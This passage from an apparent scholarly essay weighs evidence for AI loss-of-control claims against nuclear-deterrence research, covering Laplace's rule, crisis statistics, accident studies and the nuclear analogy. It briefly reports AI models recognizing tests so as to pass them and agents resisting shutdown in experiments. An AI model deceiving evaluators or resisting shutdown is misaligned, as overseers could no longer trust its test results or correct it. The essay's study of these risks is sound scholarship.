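Nobody can trace the steps that led to a loss of control, because it has not happened. By contrast, a historian who thinks fear of decline led Japan to war in 1941 can look in the cabinet's papers for the step from fear to decision. A single event would be enough to begin, as it was for the geologists who explained the extinction of the dinosaurs, but that event had already happened, so they could look for a crater.

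Comparison is also difficult, because the cause does not vary enough. Every existing system falls short of superintelligence, and people have kept control of all of them. Researchers can compare weaker models with stronger ones and see whether deception becomes more common. But such a comparison covers only part of the range, as did the survey that left out lower-paid graduates.

Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence from current models does not limit the risk from more capable ones. They are right, but the same reasoning applies to evidence of danger. If a current model's good behavior is little evidence about superintelligence, its bad behavior cannot be much evidence either. An author who counts only the bad behavior makes the claim impossible to test.

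Contested definitions add to the problem, since an author has to know what a term covers before saying what a researcher should find. Scholars may soon be able to test the claim that AGI will upset the balance of power if AGI means AI that matches people at AI research, but they may have to wait decades if it also includes all physical work. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the risk must be small, but a referee would still need to know what a researcher should look for.

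Rendall and colleagues suggest that people and a misaligned AI could face a security dilemma, in which each side fears the other and has a reason to strike first. IR scholars developed that idea for states led by humans, and studies of such states cannot show whether it applies to an AI.

Technical trends raise the same difficulty. If systems can now complete an eight-hour software task and the length of task they can complete keeps doubling every seven months, they will complete a 167-hour task, about a month's work, in roughly 31 months. This calculation assumes that the trend will continue well beyond the range in which METR measured it. Applying the result to statecraft also assumes that running a war resembles a long software project. Uuk and colleagues also warn that findings about text-based models may not apply to systems with a different design.

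### No events and no trials

People sometimes treat the lack of a past catastrophe as reassuring, but that depends on whether there has been any opportunity for one. A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace helps to show the difference. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives the probability that it will happen in the next one as

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The world has gone 81 years, from 1945 to 2026, without a two-sided nuclear war. If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of such a war at (0 + 1) ÷ (81 + 2), or about 1.2% a year. For loss of control to a superintelligence, a trial would be a year in which such a system exists. There have been no such years, so the rule gives (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 2), or one half, which is only its starting assumption before any observations.

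Laplace's rule depends on three assumptions. The event has the same unknown probability *p* in every trial. The trials are independent of one another once *p* is fixed. And before the first trial, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is where the one half comes from. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each possible value of *p* by that chance and taking the average gives

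∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Each further year without the event lowers the average a little.

These assumptions fit nuclear war badly. The danger was surely greater during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 than in most other years, and one year's politics affects the next. Only the United States had nuclear weapons until 1949, so the first four years don't really count as trials of a two-sided war. Leaving out those years raises the estimate to about 1.3%.

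Still, a long record limits how much such choices matter. If we count months instead of years, the chance of a war in the coming year remains about 1.2%. With no trials, the chance for the first year is 50% if we count years and 92% if we count months. The starting belief also matters more without a record. If a scholar begins with an average estimate of 1%, held as firmly as if it rested on 100 earlier trials, the estimate falls to about 0.6% after 81 years without the event but stays at 1% after no trials.

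Superintelligence did not exist in any of the 70 years since researchers founded the field of AI in 1956, so a skeptic should not count them as years without a loss of control. That would be like using the centuries before 1945 to show that nuclear war is rare. Citing the one half as evidence of danger would be equally wrong.

### A test that might come too late

The most decisive test of these arguments would be to build a superintelligence and see whether people could correct it, but if they could not, they would find out too late to act on the result.

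Researchers can try less dangerous tests first, but these have limits. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers cannot give a dangerous system a realistic chance to escape. For the most dangerous properties, evidence with high external validity may therefore never be available. Tests are also less informative if the system can recognize them. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is unsafe, and a safe system would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If an unsafe system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the researcher's estimate to about 8%. But if an unsafe system recognizes the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 29%.

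Like believers in a conspiracy behind the Spanish-American War, someone who believes AI is dangerous can explain away every test result that shows no danger as deception. The suspicion has some basis in the case of AI, since researchers have observed models recognizing tests. But an author who relies on this suspicion should say which results would count against the claim that AI is dangerous.

### Lindsay's objection

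Some critics think the problem goes beyond missing evidence. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) compares predictions about AGI with religious prophecies of the end times. Lindsay teaches international affairs and cybersecurity at Georgia Tech.

Lindsay's first complaint is that AGI narratives contradict themselves. His main example is a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. They say that AI will be both a key determinant of world order and a destabilizing force, and that leaders will be unable to trust their most solid intelligence, yet machines will kill with little uncertainty. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and Lindsay thinks this is why the AGI narrative can seem to support any conclusion. He also complains that definitions of AGI are "all over the map", and that AI companies and defense contractors profit from both the hopes and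 the fears. He puts the chance of AGI, in the sense of a single system that exceeds people in all cognitive areas, at "approximately zero" by 2027, 2030 or even 2041.

The charge of contradiction may be fair against Kissinger and his co-authors, but the four premises above are consistent with one another. Some of the book's claims are compatible too, since a technology can decide who dominates the world and still be dangerous to its makers. But Lindsay does identify a problem with testing, because no event could count against a prediction of both order and chaos, or both hegemony and anarchy. Vague definitions are easier to fix, because an author can choose one of the milestones and keep to it.

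Commercial incentives are a reason to discount what companies say about their products, but they do not show that the warnings are false. Rendall and colleagues point out that many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI are independent of the industry. But they share some of Lindsay's suspicion. They doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence and note that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the American technology industry.

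AI progress since November 2025 has weakened some of his premises more than others. No system yet exceeds people in every cognitive area, so nothing has refuted his forecast as he worded it. But he contrasted AGI with machines that beat people at specific tasks, such as chess and Go, and general-purpose models now do a much wider range of work. He also called it "a big if" whether AI could develop better AI without people. People still direct that work, but AI coding agents now play a crucial role in it, as Rendall and colleagues observe. A near-zero chance of AGI even by 2041 is now much harder to defend, especially if AGI is defined as matching people at most, rather than all, cognitive work.

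His deeper reason is that computers do not care about anything, so judgment about goals and values will remain human. Better performance on tasks does not settle whether he is right. But the argument about loss of control does not depend on whether computers care, because a system can pursue a complex strategy without caring about the result. The incidents of 2026 are a bigger problem for his position, because they suggest that AI agents can act against the goals people set even if they lack human judgment.

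### Criticism of the published research

Peer review has not kept weak arguments out of this literature. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions in peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, in September 2024 and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, they had 81 left. At least two of the three authors read each one.

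Many of the papers described out-of-control AI in terms of consciousness, sentience or similar mental states, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Many also gave probabilities and dates. Alexey Turchin, for example, put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look like measurement. They were most struck that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data centers, investment and politics on which any future AI would depend. One exception was a paper by Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and declining research productivity would constrain an explosion in machine intelligence.

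The review ends with questions for readers of such papers. Does the author switch from AI to AGI partway through? What would prove that AGI had arrived? Does the author consider who owns the technology and what it needs to run? An IR referee could ask the same questions about a manuscript.

Bareis and colleagues go further and conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible scenarios that policymakers should prioritize. Their method shows how authors argued, not whether they were right, so it cannot support so strong a conclusion. They also searched the literature before many of the experiments on AI agents, and they omitted preprints, where much of the technical evidence appears. Their criticism of claims about sentience does not affect the four premises, none of which involves sentience. The neglect of material and political conditions is a more serious gap,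 especially for IR scholars, who are well placed to fill it.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize the study of existential risk as a whole, including risk from AI. Researchers often define an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Cremer and Kemp ask how much of that potential has to be lost, for how long, and who decides what it is. Without answers, two researchers can't expect to agree when they apply the definition to the same risk. Cremer and Kemp also think the field favors speculative dangers. It is easier to tell a complete story about AI killing everyone than about climate change doing so, because the evidence on climate change limits what an author can claim. They would rather ask how much a process adds to overall risk, given how vulnerable societies are and how they respond.

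Cremer and Kemp are equally critical of numbers that rest on little evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and newspapers repeated the figure widely. Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear how anyone could check its accuracy. When researchers multiply such probabilities by enormous numbers of future lives, even a tiny risk outweighs every ordinary concern.

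They most directly attack technological determinism, the belief that people cannot stop a powerful technology from arriving. They cite the 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification, which seems to have curtailed research on weather as a weapon. For the four premises, this means that AI will surpass people in the domains that matter to states only if governments and companies continue to build it. Whether to continue is a political choice, and IR scholars have plenty of past cases in which states agreed to limit a weapon or failed to.

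Cremer and Kemp do not conclude, as Lindsay does, that the danger is imaginary. They call developing advanced AI particularly risky and criticize the field for rarely asking how to stop it. A scholar can therefore think the existing research is poor and still favor more caution.

### Which premises can researchers test?

Each premise combines claims about current systems with claims about future ones, so none fits into a single category. The capability premise is the easiest to test, and researchers can already check whether AI does a specific job as well as skilled people do. They can also test whether current models pursue unintended aims and whether retraining stops them. For more capable systems, they need a proxy, something they can observe in place of what they cannot. A proxy is useful only if the author can explain why it should resemble what it stands in for, and historical analogies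 depend on the same assumption of similarity.

| Claim | Can researchers test it? | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI equals or surpasses people at a named task, such as AI research | Now | Finished work by AI and by skilled people |
| Current models sometimes pursue unintended aims | Now | Experiments and incident reports |
| Developers can correct current models | Now | Behavior before and after retraining |
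| More capable models will pursue unintended aims in real use | By proxy | Trends across successive models, in realistic conditions |
| People can restrain systems more capable than themselves | By proxy | Trials in which weaker models supervise stronger ones |
| AI will greatly change economic and military power | By proxy | Early effects on growth and on military operations |
| People will keep control of a superintelligence | Not in advance | The behavior of such a system once it exists |
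| Superintelligence will transform relations between states | Not in advance | The conduct of states once one of them has it |

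## How did scholars support claims about two-sided nuclear war, which has never occurred?

Political scientists have previously had to reason about an unprecedented event. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had none, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Gavin (2021), in *A History of Things That Didn't Happen*, describes nuclear history as largely a history of events that have not occurred. Scholars have nonetheless made claims about two-sided nuclear war for eighty years, and those claims are now central to security studies. Scholars first deduced how such a war might start and what would prevent it. Later scholars studied crises, threats and false alarms, which do occur, and drew conclusions about nuclear war from them.

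### Deducing deterrence from the weapon

The strategist Bernard Brodie edited *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946, three years before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. He started from what the weapon could do. One bomb could destroy a city, no defense could stop every bomber, and a country has a limited number of cities. A state with more bombs than its rival would therefore still be vulnerable, and the fear of retaliation could deter even a state that expected to win. Brodie concluded that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to prevent wars, and that the United States should first make sure it could strike back.

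Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that owning nuclear weapons was not enough to deter an attack, although many people had come to assume it was. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. To retaliate, the United States would have to keep its bombers ready at an affordable cost, and enough of them would have to survive a surprise attack. Its leaders would have to decide to retaliate and get the order out. The bombers would then have to reach Soviet territory, get past the air defenses and destroy their targets despite any shelters.

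A failure at any step reduces what arrives, so the size of the original force is a poor guide to how much will get through. Suppose a state has 500 bombers on open airfields. If 10% survive the attack, 80% of those get the order and reach enemy territory, and half of those get through, 500 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20 bombers arrive. A state with only 200 bombers but shelters that save 60% of them would get 48 through at the same later rates. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 response to Wohlstetter, agreed that deterrence depends on "what we would have left". Its editors inferred that American strength had to be overwhelming, although the arithmetic could equally favor a small, well-protected force.

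To see why a surviving force should deter an attack, consider a leader who is thinking of striking first. The strike would gain something worth V. With probability q, the victim would retaliate and cause a loss of L. If waiting is worth zero, striking pays only when

V > q × L

If V is 10 and L is 200, the leader should strike only if the chance of retaliation is below 5%. The victim can therefore deter a strike without making retaliation certain, which helps explain why deterrence looked achievable.

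Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked at RAND, pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a leader might strike out of fear. He imagined a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Each may shoot only because he thinks the other is about to. If the leader in the example above sees a 10% chance that the rival will strike first and cause a loss of 400, waiting is worth −40. Striking then pays if 10 − 200q is greater than −40, which is true whenever the chance of retaliation is below 25%. Without the fear of being attacked, striking would pay only if that chance were below 5%.

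If both forces can survive a first strike, neither side gains much by going first, and neither has much reason to expect the other to try. A state is therefore safer when its rival's missiles are safe too. By the same reasoning, missiles hidden in submarines reassure both sides, while missile defenses around one side's cities could alarm the other. Nobody had inferred this from earlier wars, when it had seemed sensible to protect one's own people and destroy the enemy's weapons.

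Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), then asked how states could use weapons they dared not fire. He treated the power to hurt as a strategic asset, separate from the power to conquer. People had used terror and pain to get their way throughout recorded history, so he could draw on older cases. In a nuclear crisis, he argued, leaders compete by raising the risk that events will get out of hand, and the side less willing to bear that risk backs down.

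Some steps in these arguments rested on good evidence. RAND's analysts knew the range of a bomber and could estimate what a bomb would do to an airfield. They knew much less about how leaders would weigh the risks or whether officers would follow orders after an attack, and the absence of war could not settle these questions. Deterrence theory has passed what Van Evera calls a hoop test, since repeated attacks between nuclear powers would have seriously weakened it. But the political scientist John Mueller has argued that the great powers would have avoided another world war even without nuclear weapons, and his theory predicts the same peace.

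Deduction also led some experts to predict a disaster that did not happen. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism* cites a leading strategist who thought in 1960 that the world was very unlikely to survive decades of an uncontrolled arms race. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving toward a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it.

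The theory did not describe governments very well either. *What We Do, and Why it Matters* (Gavin 2014) summarizes a lecture in which Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of nuclear politics, asked why American officials had chosen weapons and plans that seemed to ignore what the theorists had shown. He wondered whether scholars had been prescribing policy when they thought they were describing it. Leaders' behavior is poor evidence for a theory they ignore, even if following the theory would be wise.

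### Two studies of crises and threats

Statistical researchers need an outcome that varies, so they studied confrontations short of nuclear war. These crises matter in themselves, because states may gain or lose a great deal even when a crisis ends peacefully. They also let researchers test part of the theory. If leaders compete by running risks, whatever makes one side more willing to run them should have affected how past crises ended.

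In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two such studies in the same issue. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, asked whether the state with the larger nuclear arsenal tends to win. His theory builds on Schelling's contest of risk-taking. A simplified version shows the logic. Suppose a state gains V if it stands firm and the other side backs down, loses C if nuclear war breaks out, and gets zero if it concedes. It should stand firm as long as the probability of war is below

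V ÷ (V + C)

If V is 10 and C is 90, the state will accept a risk of up to 10%. If C is 190, it will accept only 5%. Kroenig reasons that a state with a larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war and so can hold out longer. Using new data on 52 pairs of states in nuclear crises, he found that states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win. The result held after he controlled for conventional forces and for how states select themselves into crises. He also found some support for the idea that the political stakes matter.

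In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) asked whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others. Scholars since Schelling have distinguished compellence (making an opponent change its behavior or give something up) from deterrence. Using a dataset that Sechser had built to study compellence and introduced in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, Sechser and Fuhrmann compared 210 threats made by nuclear and non-nuclear states over nine decades. Threats by nuclear states succeeded at about the same rate as threats by other states.

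Their explanation is that a compellent threat works best when the challenger could seize what it wants or could carry out the punishment without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons rarely help with either. A state that wants a piece of territory gains little by contaminating it with radiation, and the first state to use nuclear weapons since 1945 would suffer badly in other ways.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
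|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the side with more nuclear weapons win crises? | Do nuclear states make more effective threats? |
| Cases | 52 dyads in nuclear crises | 210 compellent threats |
| Comparison | Larger arsenals with smaller ones | Nuclear states with non-nuclear ones |
| Success | A state achieves its goals in the crisis | The target gives in to the demand |
| Finding | Superiority helps | Nuclear weapons make little difference |

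The two studies cover many of the same confrontations but count them differently. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that Western forces leave West Berlin, but they stayed. A researcher who studies threats would record a Soviet failure, which suggests that nuclear weapons are poor tools of blackmail. A researcher who studies crises could record an American success and note that the United States had the larger arsenal. Both could be right if nuclear superiority helps a state keep what it has but not take more. On the IR blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) himself traced the disagreement to different variables and data. CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014), by Colin Kahl, also considered how both findings could hold.

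Other critics examined the studies' assumptions. Alexandre Debs noted on Good Authority, a political science website, that Kroenig assumes a state with more weapons would fare better in a nuclear war. Many theorists reject this because they think extra weapons no longer change the result once each side can destroy the other. In the formula above, C would then be equally enormous for both states, and superiority would give neither an advantage. Because the dispute is about what a nuclear war would be like, even a study of crises depends on a judgment about an event that has never happened. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev also challenged Kroenig's result in *Survivability Not Superiority*. As the title indicates, they think an arsenal's ability to survive an attack, which was Wohlstetter's concern, matters rather than its size.

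A more general problem is that leaders choose when to make threats. Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disputes, and in 40 of them its rival gives way before any threat. The state makes threats in the other 60 and succeeds in 18. A non-nuclear state also has 100 disputes, but no rival gives way early, so it makes 100 threats and succeeds in 30. In a dataset of threats, both states have a 30% success rate, although the nuclear state got its way 58 times and the other only 30. The opposite bias could also occur if nuclear states become bold and make demands that nobody would accept.

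*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) argues that neither camp in this debate has adequately accounted for such choices. An earlier version, *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024), said that both sides had drawn unwarranted conclusions. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) gives another reason for the conflicting results. Crises between nuclear states do not all work in the same way, so a study's findings depend on which cases the researcher includes and how the researcher codes them. More than a decade of work by skilled statisticians has not settled the question, even though crises and threats, unlike nuclear wars, have happened many times.

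### Gavin's objection

The historian Francis Gavin reviewed the two studies in 2014 for a forum run by H-Diplo and ISSF, an online network of historians and security scholars. He thought the statistics focused on the wrong cases. His main example was the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1958 to 1962, which included the crises over Berlin and Cuba and which he considers the most dangerous of the nuclear age. If a method cannot explain those years, he argued, it is not very reassuring that it can explain confrontations over Haiti or El Salvador, where nuclear weapons may have played no part.

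Gavin accepts that averages are useful for some questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer. But medical researchers have far more than 52 or 210 cases, and for nuclear crises he cares most about the exceptions. He quotes the statistician David Freedman's nightmare, in which the astronomer Kepler learns statistics, fits the best circular orbit to Mars, adds a variable to account for the one exceptional observation, and publishes. In reality, the observations that did not fit a circle led Kepler to the ellipse.

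He also doubts that researchers can define the cases. Scholars disagree about when a crisis becomes nuclear and about who won. A crisis can also change while it lasts. If John F. Kennedy had been forced to decide about the missiles in Cuba on October 16, 1962, he might have chosen very differently than he did twelve days later, after his advisers had argued and learned, even though the military balance had not changed.

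Officials responsible for nuclear policy most want to know why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945 and how to keep it that way. Gavin's most serious point is that political scientists rarely study this question, because they have little incentive to work on an outcome that does not vary.

Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Sechser (2014) answered Gavin jointly in *The Case for Using Statistics to Study Nuclear Security*, despite their disagreement with one another. In passages that Gavin quotes, they called qualitative methods "particularly ill equipped for assessing causality" and said that outsiders cannot always check such research easily. They also warned that a lack of archival evidence for an event does not show that it didn't happen. Gavin replied that all three had used case studies in their work to show how causes operate, and that historians constantly argue over one another's evidence.

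In a separate response that July, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2014) made a better case for statistics. Nobody can identify an exceptional crisis without knowing what a typical one looks like, and a scholar who studies only famous cases may miss a broad pattern. They had themselves found that nuclear states do not make more effective threats, which contradicted several long-standing theories. They also pointed out that documents can omit what everyone takes for granted. Leaders in a crisis may be so aware of the other side's nuclear weapons that they never mention them, in which case scholars can see the effect only in the leaders' behavior.

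They conceded that statistics cannot answer every question and were by then writing a book with more than a dozen case studies. But in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* on that book, Dan Reiter noted that there have been only 19 overt nuclear threats. He compared the other cases to drivers obeying a traffic officer who carries a gun, when the gun probably has nothing to do with why they obey.

Gavin is right that neither dataset contains a nuclear war, and that the causes of success in a crisis may differ from the causes of catastrophe. His preferred method has the same gap, however. Historians can use the documents from October 1962 to explain why Kennedy and Khrushchev drew back, but not to establish what would have happened if a local commander had acted on his own, which is the possibility that makes the crisis so alarming.

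### False alarms, accidents and luck

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces as cases in their own right and used them to compare two theories from the study of organizations. According to the first, careful organizations can run dangerous technology safely if they make safety a priority, build in backups and learn from mistakes. According to the second, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it.

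The American nuclear forces were a hard test for the pessimistic theory because they had strong reasons to be careful and had never had an accidental detonation. Sagan still found many close calls. On the night of October 25, 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots running to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

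False alarms are useful evidence because accidental war would require several failures in a row, and researchers can observe the early ones. Suppose a false warning has to get past three checks, each of which catches nine out of ten errors. If the checks are independent, one false warning in 1,000 gets through. If two of them rely on the same faulty radar and fail together, one in 100 does. Sagan's cases show that backups can fail together and sometimes cause the trouble themselves. No leader has ever ordered a launch because of a false warning, so the probability of that last step remains a guess.

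An optimist can read the same incidents as evidence of safety, because somebody caught each error in time. To choose between the two readings, a researcher has to ask how each error was caught. A procedure that worked as intended will probably work again, but if an error was caught only because an officer happened to be near the runway, the next one may not be.

Some scholars conclude that luck was decisive. Suri (2021), in *The Nuclear Military-Industrial Complex*, quotes the historian Martin Sherwin's verdict on the Cuban crisis that "the indispensable ingredient was luck". The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who studies luck, argued in a 2017 article in the *European Journal of International Security* that scholars and officials are too confident that leaders can manage nuclear crises, partly because they treat each peaceful ending as proof of good management. Kennedy could not have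 controlled the danger from the Soviet submarines near Cuba, for example, because he did not know that they carried nuclear torpedoes. American ships dropped small explosive charges to force one of them to the surface. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire and another officer talked him out of it, though witnesses disagree about how close he came.

The absence of nuclear war since the first Soviet test in 1949 is strong evidence against a yearly risk as high as 5%, but it is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%. The chance of avoiding war in all 77 years would have been about 2% (0.95⁷⁷) at a yearly risk of 5%, 46% at 1%, and 93% at 0.1%. Over a century, a yearly risk of 1% amounts to a 63% chance of war, and a risk of 0.1% to a 10% chance. Because the absence of war is weak evidence for choosing between these two risks, the case for 1% depends heavily on the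 close calls.

Historians who study luck also have a biased sample, since they can study only the crises that the world survived. They have to argue about what would have happened if the officer had been absent or the captain more determined. Such counterfactual arguments are easier to defend when they change only one small thing in the record. Sagan could do this because he knew which aircraft, alarm and orders were involved.

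### What made these claims acceptable, and does advanced AI qualify?

Nuclear strategists had no two-sided nuclear war to study, but they had evidence of what the weapons did. Investigators had surveyed the damage in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to test hundreds of bombs. A critic could dispute Wohlstetter's views about Soviet intentions and still accept that a nuclear strike would destroy bombers on an open airfield. Scholars who write about superintelligence have no example of the technology or of its use against a rival state, and no measurement like a blast radius from which to calculate what it could do.

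The events that scholars studied in place of nuclear war, such as false alarms, were also closer to the real danger than today's AI incidents are. The pilots at Volk Field were running to real nuclear weapons, under the officers and procedures that would have governed a war. When an AI agent breaks a rule or resists a shutdown in an experiment, the system is weaker than the superintelligence that the argument is about. Researchers can study such incidents much as Sagan studied false alarms, by asking which safeguard failed and what stopped the damage. The comparison is good for current systems, but such incidents are only a proxy for superintelligence.

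Deterrence theorists could at least assume that the decision makers were human. Schelling's example of the homeowner and the burglar is useful because readers know something about fear. A similar argument about an AI system would also need a premise about how the system weighs gains and losses.

AI plainly meets one condition, which is demand for answers. In the Cold War, the government paid for the research and sometimes used it. The title page of Brodie's *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1965) lists the US Air Force as its sponsor. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, in Texas National Security Review, describes a memo on the Berlin crisis that Schelling wrote for Kennedy, arguing that the United States should brandish nuclear weapons for different purposes than its strategists had in mind. RAND and a research center at Harvard also brought in natural scientists,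 engineers, social scientists and humanities scholars, according to CNAS (2014). Governments now support research on AI risk too, and AI companies pay for much of it.

Demand for this work explains why people wrote and read it, but doesn't show that it was correct. The Air Force had an interest in what RAND concluded about bombers, just as AI companies have an interest in what researchers conclude about their models. Officials also didn't necessarily want theory. Gavin cites a survey of senior national security officials, who found history and regional studies more useful than political science and often dismissed formal models and statistics.

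Much of the early work also appeared outside refereed journals. Brodie published his argument in an edited book, and Schelling published his in two books of his own. RAND issued Wohlstetter's paper, and *Foreign Affairs*, a policy magazine, published a version in January 1959. *International Security* did not exist until 1976. By the time Kroenig, Sechser and Fuhrmann submitted their articles, scholars had decades of crises to count, and referees had come to expect them to do so. Authors who write about advanced AI can also publish through think tanks, books and preprints, but if they submit a purely deductive argument to a journal, they face referees whom Brodie and Wohlstetter never had to satisfy.

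## Does the comparison with nuclear weapons supply the missing case?

Authors who have no past case of superintelligence can look to a comparable one, usually the arrival of nuclear weapons. Scientists foresaw these weapons, governments raced to build them, and diplomats tried to control them. Whether states' behavior at that time is evidence about AI depends on how the two situations are alike.

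### When an analogy is evidence

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different things, whether or not the things resemble each other. A water pipe looks nothing like an electrical wire, but in both, a difference in pressure or voltage drives a flow against resistance.

People use analogies both to find ideas and to support conclusions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* calls the heuristic and justificatory roles. Engineers use an analogy to support a conclusion when they predict the stresses in a planned structure from a fluid model. They can do this because the equations for an ideal fluid resemble those for a twisted beam. A heuristic analogy only has to lead someone to a good question, which it can do even if the two things turn out to differ.

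The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general formula separates good analogies from bad ones. According to *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020), he thinks each inference gets its strength from a particular fact that connects the two things. That fact is the shared mathematics for the engineers, and usually a shared cause in world politics. An author who wants to use a nuclear case as evidence about AI therefore has to establish why events turned out as they did, show that the same causes are present for AI, and check that nothing new would offset them. Other similarities add nothing, however many there are. For example, scientists warned the public about both technologies, but that is little evidence about whether states will agree to inspections unless the warnings affected the outcome in the 1940s.

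Political leaders often skip these steps. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He argues that officials used analogies to work out what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake, and whether an option was likely to succeed, morally right or dangerous, as well as to sell policies they had already chosen. They took the Korean War as a sign that the United States could stop a communist advance by raising the pressure gradually, and the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler as a sign that giving way would invite more aggression. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was a warning, but it had less influence.

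Khong draws on psychology to explain why officials often choose poor analogies. People tend to pick an analogy for its surface similarities and keep it despite contrary evidence. Korea and Vietnam were both Asian countries divided between a communist north and a non-communist south, but in Korea an army had crossed a border in 1950, while in South Vietnam the government was also fighting an insurgency among its own people. "A race between two superpowers for a dangerous technology" is also a surface description. It might apply to both nuclear weapons and AI, but we couldn't infer from it whether the two races will end alike.

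### What scholars take from nuclear history

Scholars are usually more careful, but many of them are not using the comparison as evidence either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy reports, then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI risk or governance, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. These criteria would exclude a study that concluded only that a nuclear case has no bearing on AI, so the review is a good guide to how people use the comparison but not to how often it holds.

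Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

| Problem area | Nuclear material | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Early development and control | The years from the discovery of fission to the first plans for international control | Radical proposals can briefly get a serious hearing |
| International security | Deterrence and arms races | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and arms control treaties | Governments could track advanced chips as they track uranium |
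| Domestic safety regulation | Nuclear power regulators and liability law | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set threshold |

Her main finding is that authors use the comparison for several purposes that do not require close similarity. They take from it concepts for describing competition between states and lessons about policies that may fail. They also use it to widen the range of options that people are willing to discuss, since officials once seriously considered handing the bomb to an international body.

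A referee would probably not count the borrowed concepts as evidence. One model in the review, by Stafford and colleagues, combines the fears that drive an arms race with the uncertainty of a race for a patent. In this model, spending on safety can increase risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. A referee would judge that result by the model's assumptions. Some of them come from the Cold War, but that would not make the result more likely to be true. Borrowed concepts can still be a contribution in a journal that accepts untested theories, as *International Security* does.

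Precedents for radical options are modest evidence. The international plans of 1946 are enough to answer a critic who says that no government with a monopoly on a weapon would ever discuss giving it up, but they do not show that a government is likely to actually give one up.

Warnings are harder to classify, and Hatz may underestimate how much similarity an author needs to make one. Many scholars argue that an "IAEA for AI" would struggle because software is harder to monitor than uranium. This argument depends on a difference between the two technologies, and its evidence is a fact about software. Others argue that an AI agreement will fail if it locks in one country's lead, because the Soviet Union rejected a nuclear plan that seemed to do this. That inference works only if the same cause would operate again, so the two cases must be similar in that respect.

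Some authors openly choose the comparison for convenience. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give three reasons for relying on nuclear arms control: the dangers are comparably large, the record of agreements between hostile superpowers is the most extensive, and AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. Those intuitions make the argument easier to explain, but readers may also accept it too easily. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that replacing nuclear weapons with AI in a short history of the Cold War shows a similar story unfolding. That history ends with each side able to destroy the other, no matter how many more weapons either built. Competition over AI may never reach such a point, because a better system might always bring a further advantage.

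### The Baruch Plan

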